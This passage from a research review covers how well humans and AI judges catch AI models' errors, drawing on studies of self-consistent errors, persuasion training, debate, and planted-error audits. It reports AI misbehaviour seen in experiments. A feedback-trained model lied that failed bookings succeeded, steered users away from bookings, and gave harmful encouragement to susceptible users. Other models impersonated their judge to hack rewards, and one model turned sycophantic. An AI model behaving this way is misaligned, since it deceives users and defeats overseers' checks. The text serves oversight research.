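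These results show that people often miss errors, but not that they miss more of a newer model's errors, because the published curves plot mistakes by difficulty, not by model. Early models often responded with text that did not answer the question, which users could dismiss at a glance. Models trained on instructions or human feedback did this much less and gave plausible wrong answers more often. Some of the base models' errors in the study by Zhu and colleagues may have been easy to catch because they also did not answer the question.

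### Errors that a model repeats

A common way to check an AI model without expert knowledge is to ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that this check misses. They call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 more answers, generated with some randomness, all have the same meaning.

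Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one attempt to the next. But they made about as many self-consistent errors, which recur across attempts, as smaller models did, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a greater share of larger models' errors.

The table shows how well four kinds of automatic detector separated wrong answers from right ones. The score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover four models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

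| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| How probable the model found its own wording | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| The model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| A classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The detector based on disagreement fails largely by definition, because a self-consistent error produces no disagreement. (One of the rewriting methods that Zhu and colleagues propose also looks for differences between repeated answers, so it would miss these errors too.) The other three detectors don't compare repeated answers, so their lower scores show that these errors resemble right answers in other ways too.

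Tan and colleagues did not test people, and someone who knows the subject might spot a repeated error as easily as any other. The finding matters most for users who rely on the model's consistency because they cannot judge the answer themselves.

A different model may be better at detecting self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a classifier based on a second model's internal activity raised the best detector's score on these errors to 0.81–0.93.

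The choice of rater can affect a comparison of models. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six AI models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself, after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each rater was and how easily raters accepted each model's errors in general. Having the models solve the question again without seeing the earlier answer helped little, because they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases.

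If an evaluator let each model rate its own answers, the model's errors would look harder to detect than they are for an independent checker. This problem does not directly affect Zhu and colleagues' results, because none of their raters was among the seven models they compared.

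## Whether training for approval or persuasion costs accuracy

Raters caught a smaller share of wrong answers after preference training, but that comparison could not show whether the models had learned to be more convincing. Other experiments reward a model directly for persuading people, pleasing users or satisfying a judge. The model may change someone's opinion, win their approval, or get a wrong claim past them while they are checking it. Only the last outcome shows how hard the model's errors are to detect. A voter, for example, may change their mind because of true facts, and a shopper may prefer a livelier product description without considering whether it is accurate.

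### Changing opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 UK adults in which 19 AI models tried to change people's views on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. An AI model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a subset, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

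To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the reward model was used to select the reply with the largest predicted shift from at least 12 candidates. With Llama models, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinions by 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not published the details of how it trained each version, so the reason for these differences is unclear.

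Inaccuracy itself does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the models and instructions that produced the most claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it did not become significantly more persuasive.

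Greater persuasiveness does not always mean lower accuracy either. Among models with the same chat training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training Llama models on the most persuasive earlier conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points without significantly changing how persuasive the models were.

The human participants reported an opinion and did not have to decide whether any claim was true. The study therefore measured how often persuasive models make errors, but not how often people notice them. The number of claims could still make checking harder. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. Someone who spent nine minutes checking would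 have 24 seconds per claim, compared with over a minute and a half in an average conversation.

### Winning approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would appeal to an audience of 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini. The personas compared two messages at a time, and El and Zou trained the model on the one that most personas chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the personas' comments. The personas saw only the messages, so they could not check a pitch against the original product description or a post against the news article behind it.

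El and Zou then used another AI model, GPT-4o, to check for false or harmful content. It flagged more after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem type they tested. The size of the change varied widely. With the second training method, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. When the researchers described the personas by age, income and similar details instead of by biography, misrepresented products and populist language still became more common, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average.

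The paper's headline 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is weak evidence. The deceptive share of Llama's pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a sample of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those runs it found the same share of deceptive pitches before and after training.

A test with people had a clearer result. Participants were asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy the product, and they chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Too few of its pitches contained additional false claims for these to explain much of the preference. Participants were also choosing what appealed to them rather than looking for errors. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A reader with the description at hand could notice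 this in seconds. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

#### Feedback from users

In an earlier experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, a simple case of the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe.

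The researchers then had another AI model remove conversations it considered harmful from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This behaviour is harder to detect because the question contains no false statement, while a user who had been lied to about a booking would eventually discover that the ticket did not exist.

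Harmful behaviour can also be rare enough for an evaluator to miss. In simulated therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and give them that encouragement, while treating the others appropriately. Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users) did not reveal the change.

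All the users were models, and the booking result depends on their being unable to check whether a booking was made. A real traveller could look for a confirmation email before rating the conversation. But if developers collect the rating as soon as the conversation ends, the model receives its reward before the traveller finds out.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The usual tests and a trial with some users had looked positive. A few expert testers had felt that something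 was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy.

The withdrawal shows that user approval can push a widely used model in a direction its developer does not want. It is weaker evidence about how hard errors are to detect, because OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no measurement of whether the updated model made more factual errors or whether users missed more of them. Many users noticed the flattery within days, but flattery is easier to recognise than a factual error.

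### One adviser or two

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether persuasion leads judges to the wrong answer. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that AI advisers could read but they could not. In one arrangement, one adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. In the other, two advisers argued for opposite answers. A tool marked which of the advisers' quotations appeared in the story, and both arrangements had the same total word limit.

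| Help for the judge | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed advisers | 88% | 76% |

The researchers made the advisers more persuasive by having them write up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a separate AI rated most likely to persuade the judge. As the advisers became more persuasive, the AI judge became less accurate when it heard from only one adviser, but more accurate when it heard from two on opposing sides.

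Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at arguing for right answers, so choosing the best of several arguments mainly helped a lone adviser defend wrong answers. When two advisers competed, the same selection helped the adviser with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. Persuasive skill then helped the judge because one adviser always had a reason to expose the other's mistake.

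The evidence from human judges is more limited. They were more accurate with two advisers than with one, but the researchers varied persuasiveness less systematically for them than for AI judges. In a smaller experiment, human judges were less accurate after debates between two weaker models than after debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo. This fits the results with AI judges, although the questions were different.

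How far this applies to a checker who has the evidence depends on why the judges were wrong. The researchers read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong human verdicts. When judges heard only one adviser, 74% of the errors involved a judge who could not get the adviser to reveal an important passage, which someone with the story could have searched for. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories answered 89% of questions from the same difficult set correctly, about the same share as the judges who heard two advisers.

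The AI judge's accuracy fell in both arrangements when advisers could only make arguments, without quotations that the tool had checked. Khan and colleagues warn that without a way to verify evidence, an adviser on the wrong side could invent a different story.

### Training a model against an AI judge

Unlike the advisers in that study, the model in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) learned from the judge's verdicts. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school arithmetic problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept the model's accuracy low and gave the judge many errors to assess.

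The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Other AI models not involved in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The table shows results from one of three training runs.

| Judge | False approval rate before training | False approval rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
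| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

For the judge used in training, the escape rate rose from about 51% of all answers to about 72%. The judge accepted around 96% of correct answers both before and after, so a general readiness to approve doesn't fully explain the change. Its sensitivity (*d′* in signal detection theory) fell from about 1.4 to 0.5. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose slightly and the judge did not become more lenient, which suggests that rewarding the judge's approval caused the change.

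Accuracy barely changed, so the errors probably didn't just move to harder questions. But Zhou did not compare identical mistakes, so we can't separate the effects of persuasion and selection.

The effect does not always appear. With a Gemma model, training made the judge more lenient towards wrong answers in three of five runs. A more accurate model also makes fewer errors for the judge to miss. When Qwen3-4B could reason at length, it answered about 84% of a related set of problems correctly, and after training the judge overstated its accuracy by only 8.6 percentage points.

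An AI judge may also fall for tricks that would not work on a person. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as its judge. The reward kept rising as accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant, such as a statement that the judge was convinced. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A human reader would probably find the fake verdicts suspicious, so a rise in an AI judge's false approval rate does not always mean that people would also miss more errors.

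#### Adding an opponent during training

Kenton and colleagues also trained the model to criticise its own solutions. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution, and the solver when the judge accepted it. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than without the critic, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

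The critic could also mislead the judge. In early trials without a length limit, it won almost every time by writing more, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer, which left less space to explain subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis, and the judge often believed it. Giving the solver a second reply partly made up for the weaker judge.

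*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 study of debate on programming and puzzle tasks, found that an opposing critic helped reliably only when it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could after hearing one side.

### Checkers who can work out the answer

Zhou's judge could have caught most of the errors it approved, since it solved 93% of the arithmetic problems on its own. When Zhou told it to recompute each answer before giving a verdict, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, which was visible in both cases.

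A judge that really works independently can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. If it solves a share *a* of the relevant problems correctly, then

*false approval rate ≤ 1 − a*

For this judge, the limit is about 7%, so a rate of 71.9% shows that the proposed answers were influencing its calculations. The errors had become more convincing, but they were still not hard to find for a judge that did the calculations itself.

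This protection depends on how well the judge can solve the problem itself. Zhou repeated the test on programs, using the judge to choose the best of 16 attempts at each problem. An 8-billion-parameter judge overstated the success rate of the chosen programs by 37.8 percentage points, and writing its own solution first reduced the overstatement to 22.7 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the overstatement grew from 58.8 to 63.7 points. The method also needs answers that a judge can compare exactly, which rules out most reports and advice.

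Zhou did not test people, and people with evidence do not always use it well. The programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could test the code, but they still approved more wrong programs after the model was trained. The persuasion results therefore apply most to checkers who cannot get the evidence or lack the time or skill to use it, and least to those who work out the answer independently before reading the model's argument.

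## How well people find planted errors

Checkers miss errors even when they have the evidence in front of them. To measure how often, researchers can plant a known mistake in a paper, an image or a program and count how many checkers notice it. Because the researchers know where each mistake is, they can calculate the detection probability directly, without the blind audit that natural errors require.

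Psychologists and journal editors used this method long before language models existed. One of their main findings is that people miss the same mistake more often when mistakes are rare. The false approval rate can therefore rise as a model becomes more accurate, even if its errors are no harder to recognise.

### Journal reviewers

For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three test papers, then sent the same papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which gives detection probabilities of 29%, 30% and 33%.

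If a reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each of nine errors, the chance of missing all of them would be only about 5%, so these figures do not mean that about 70% of flawed papers would get past a reviewer. Reviewers may also have noticed more errors than they reported, because someone who has found two serious faults has little reason to list the rest. But if a paper had just one major error and reviewers found it 29% of the time, about seven in ten reviewers would miss it.

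Reviewers found biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments, more often than any other error. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject. Finding the error may have led reviewers to reject, or careful reviewers may have been more likely both to find it and to reject.

Some of the reviewers received face-to-face training and others a self-taught package, but neither improved detection by much. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

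### Why people miss rare errors more often

Rarity cannot explain what the BMJ reviewers missed, since every test paper had 14 errors, but it has a large effect in other kinds of checking. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like those from an airport baggage scanner. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did, as reported in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007). Targets had become 50 times rarer, but the share of all images with a missed target fell only about 12-fold, from 3.5% to 0.3%.

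It can be sensible for a checker to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose a checker notices a warning sign that is ten times as common in wrong outputs as in right ones. If half of all outputs are wrong, the odds are 10 to 1 that this one is wrong, so the checker should reject it. If only 1 in 100 is wrong, the odds are 10 to 99, or a 9% chance that this one is wrong. A checker who wants to be right as often as possible would then approve it despite the same warning sign.

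In signal detection terms, rarity should change the checker's bias, *c*, and leave sensitivity, *d′*, alone. The usual model assumes that the suspicion a checker feels follows one normal curve for right outputs and another, centred *d′* higher, for wrong ones. A level of suspicion *x* above the midpoint between the two centres is exp(*d′x*) times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. To make as few mistakes as possible, the checker should reject once this ratio exceeds (1 − *q*)/*q*, the odds that an output is right. The best bias is therefore

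*c = ln[(1 − q)/q] / d′*

The best bias is zero when half of the outputs are wrong and rises as errors become rarer. It is lower at every error rate if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, but it still rises as errors become rarer.

Fleck and Mitroff's own experiment shows the predicted pattern. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among up to 18 grey, partly blurred objects, and varied how many of the images contained a tool. The table shows the results for the ten participants who could not correct their answers. The last two columns are calculated from the group's average rates using the standard formulas.

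| Images with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The miss rate tripled while sensitivity stayed the same. The shift in bias was about three-quarters of the one that the formula recommends.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, people were more biased towards answering that there was no target, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The average shift in bias may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than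 half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, they nearly always learn that there was nothing to find, which strengthens their expectation of finding nothing. People who check AI output at work seldom learn right away whether each decision was correct, so the effect on them may be smaller than in these experiments.

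Caruso and colleagues also describe an opposite effect in tasks where people classify borderline items without feedback. As one category becomes rarer, people start to include more doubtful cases in it. Someone reviewing an increasingly accurate model might therefore start objecting to trivial flaws.

#### Haste, unusual errors and extra checkers

In fast searches, people sometimes see the target but press the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff let the other ten participants press a key during the next image to reverse their last answer. When 2% of the images contained a tool, these participants missed 27% of the tools before corrections and 10% after.

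Fleck and Mitroff conclude that rarity does not raise the miss rate when people can correct themselves. But after corrections, participants still missed 4% of tools when they were common and 10% when they were rare, and a group of ten is too small to rule out a real difference. Fleck and Mitroff also point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while their participants took less than three seconds per image. Approving an AI agent's commands one after another probably resembles this fast search more than reading a report does.

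People also tend to miss more targets of the kinds that rarely appear. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a game about spotting 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the gap may come from what the items looked like. But if training removes a model's common errors and leaves many unusual ones, a checker may not think to look for any particular kind.

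Rarity doesn't always make things harder to detect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which neither experts nor novices missed rarer lesions more often than common ones. One explanation it gives is that the task was fairly easy. If so, people may notice obvious errors even when they are rare.

Adding more checkers can fail to reduce misses when each one misses most of the errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of how people label data for AI systems, found that combining several people's judgements reduced misses in most conditions, but not in one where targets made up 10% of the items and individuals missed more than half of the targets.

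A majority vote among independent, equally accurate checkers reduces misses only if each checker catches the error more than half the time. If three such checkers each miss an error 30% of the time, the majority misses it 22% of the time. If each misses it 60% of the time, the majority misses it 65% of the time. Rejecting the output whenever any checker objects would reduce that 65% to 22% but would also produce more false alarms.

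### Radiologists at work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether rarity affects experts in their daily work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This slow pace raised cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1% of cases, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted mammogram. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

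The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six readers in the session, and seven were found by all six. The missed cancers were therefore visible to specialists who expected to see some.

The radiologists gave false alarms on 27% of the normal mammograms in the session, compared with 20% in the clinic. Calculated from these averages, *c* fell from about 0.2 in the clinic to −0.3 in the session, so they were more willing to report a cancer. But *d′* also rose, from about 1.4 to 1.8, which a change in bias alone would not explain. The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, since there were only 50 cancers, or to other differences between a clinic and a laboratory.

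Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than frequency. They argue that motivation probably doesn't explain the gap, since the radiologists should have cared more about cases they took for real patients than about test cases. The result is good evidence that a test full of errors can overstate the share of errors the same people catch at work, though it is less certain how much of the gap comes from rarity.

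### Watching a system that usually works

People may also miss a failure because they are attending to something else. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught was constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

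After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine's reliability kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

The experiment suggests that people become less watchful when they monitor a steadily reliable system while doing other work. Someone who checks AI output between meetings is in roughly that position, while a judge in an evaluation has nothing else to do and may catch more errors. Because the experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, it does not show that higher accuracy alone makes people less watchful.

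### Mistakes in AI-written code

Programmers can miss AI errors even when the errors are common and nothing else competes for their attention. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on natural errors made by two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The programmers saw a series of functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. About half of the assertions were wrong, meaning they would reject some correct results.

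One function, for example, returns the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1]. A wrong assertion kept the repeats from the first list, so [1, 1] would have passed and the correct result would have failed.

The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49% of the wrong ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. These rates give a *d′* of about 0.6 and a *c* of about 0.3. The programmers leaned slightly towards approval, but the larger problem was that they could hardly distinguish correct assertions from wrong ones.

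In a follow-up study, ten developers who described their reasoning aloud often compared each part of an assertion with the function's documentation. An assertion can match the documentation's wording and still get the logic wrong, which helps explain why the programmers overlooked some of the errors. Kaufman and colleagues had left out assertions that were trivial, very long or wrong only in their syntax, so the remaining errors were probably harder to spot than the models' average mistake.

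### A coding agent with silent defects

Natural errors give a researcher little control over what the checker sees, so Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted defects in the work of a coding agent, an AI system that edits a program directly. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described examining a system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job. Several realised they were checking too little only when something visibly went wrong.

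The main experiment had 36 participants who knew at least basic Python. Each used the agent to write six short functions in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a silent defect and one had a visible defect. Each function had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand it over. Functions with silent defects passed these checks, while those with visible defects failed and a comment explained the problem.

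Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. The instructions told them that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The table shows how much this varied by task. The times include tasks where participants missed the defect.

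| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6.1 min |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 10.1 min |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 (45%) | 6.4 min |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not the latest one | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7.9 min |
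| Attendance | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 7.3 min |
| Timetable conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 (8%) | 8.7 min |

Each rate is imprecise because it comes from 11 or 12 people, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap as wide as the one between billing and timetable conflicts. All six defects passed the same kind of automatic check, so passing does little to predict how easily a person will find the remaining defects.

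Experience with Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

#### Where the checking went wrong

Few of the misses came from people who did not check at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues used the recordings to work out what happened to the 43 defects that participants did not fix:

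- In 6 cases, the participant relied on the required checks alone.
- In 23, the participant checked in a generic way, for instance by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5, the participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5, the participant produced evidence that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

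Participants noticed 32 of the 71 defects (45%), slightly more than they fixed. Most of the failures happened before participants had anything on the screen that would reveal the defect. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example would not expose the missing refunds, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

This is a problem for the exponential model of checking, in which every extra minute has some chance of revealing the error. More time helps only if the checker uses it on a test that the error could cause to fail. Someone who reruns an uninformative example for ten minutes has no chance of finding the refund error.

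#### Confidence and time

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 on a 5-point scale for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix (79%). In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish fixed defects from missed ones.

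Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of the extra time is a result of detection, because someone who finds a defect then has to repair it and test the repair. Suspecting a problem may also have led people to stay longer. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have exposed the missed defects.

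Comparing the six tasks gives another reason for caution. Participants spent the least time on billing, where they fixed the most defects, and almost nine minutes on timetable conflicts, where only one of 12 succeeded. To estimate how long detection takes, researchers would have to record when each participant first noticed the defect, or randomly assign participants to different time limits.

#### After a visible failure

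Seeing the agent fail may have made participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%), so one success may be enough to restore trust.

The evidence is thin, however, because only six people contributed to the 9%. Detection also did not improve overall, as participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. The order of the tasks affected which defects people saw, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They describe the result as suggestive.

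### What planted errors can and cannot measure

A detection rate for planted errors depends heavily on which errors researchers choose. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 57% of the silent defects in the three easiest tasks and 22% in the three hardest. Neither rate applies to coding agents in general, and the researchers say their overall result is also specific to the defects they sampled.

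Planted errors are more useful for comparisons that keep the errors the same and change something else. Evans and colleagues could attribute the gap between 30% and 12% to the setting because the cancers were the same in both. Researchers can also use this method to compare groups of checkers, time limits or ways of presenting an answer.

Planting errors can also isolate the effect of persuasion. A researcher could put the same wrong figure into reports by an older and a newer model and see whether people miss it more often in the newer model's prose. But because the researcher would have chosen the error, the experiment could not show whether training had made the newer model's own errors harder to detect. Testing that requires errors that the models made themselves, like those that Wen and colleagues or Kaufman and colleagues used.

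Planted errors may also fit their surroundings differently from natural ones. A wrong number inserted into a sound report can clash with the text around it, which gives the reader a clue. A model that makes an early mistake may carry it through the rest of its argument, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues found with stronger models, so the text stays consistent. Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones, because a researcher who wants a demanding test can make them subtler than a typical mistake. Determining which kind is harder to detect requires giving both to the same checkers.

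Participants who suspect that a study contains planted errors may look harder than they would at work. In the coding study, two-thirds of the agent's functions were faulty. After participants saw their first-round results, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made additional checks in about the same share of tasks as before, but the checks were better aimed. One participant inferred from the results that there "might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also account for some of the improvement.

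Low stakes can have the opposite effect. Another participant said the tasks felt unimportant and not worth much effort. It is therefore hard to predict whether a laboratory result is too high or too low for a given workplace, although in the comparison of clinic and laboratory, the same people caught more in the laboratory.

A study also needs some error-free work to reveal false alarms. Evans and colleagues included 50 normal mammograms, but every paper that Schroter and colleagues sent out contained errors.

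They suggest that hospitals could plant known cases in the normal workload as a routine audit. This would keep errors rare and leave people unaware of which cases are tests. Such an audit needs a way to stop planted errors from doing harm. Evans and colleagues used fictitious patients and kept the planted cases out of official interpretation. A company that planted bugs in its own software would have to remove every bug its reviewers missed before release.

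## Making errors easier to find without changing the answers

Researchers can also use planted errors to test ways of helping the checker. In one trial, people located far more errors when the same reasoning appeared as a graph instead of plain text. In another, people who read an AI model's explanation missed more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the source document. Both trials held the error rate fixed, so they are the clearest evidence that errors can become easier or harder to detect without changing in frequency. Researchers have tested rewritten explanations and newer training methods mainly on AI checkers, so it is less certain that these methods help people.

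### The same reasoning in a clearer layout

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested four layouts on 125 undergraduates. Each student judged ten worked solutions to grade-school math problems and picked out the faulty step in any they thought wrong. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different kind, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. The students had no time limit.

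The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four layouts. The first was ordinary text. The other three were interactive and showed the same steps in highlighted text, in lines of simplified code, or in a graph that linked each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

| Layout | Faulty steps located | Correct verdicts | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 66.1% | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
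| Highlighted text | 79.3% | 80.6% | 59.5 s |
| Simplified code | 80.1% | 82.5% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.2% | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

Students failed to locate 14.8% of the faulty steps with the graph, compared with 33.9% with plain text. They took no longer with the graph, and no two layouts had a statistically significant difference in time. Under the exponential model of checking, these figures would mean that the time needed to detect an error fell from about 60 seconds to 30. This estimate is rough because the students decided when to stop.

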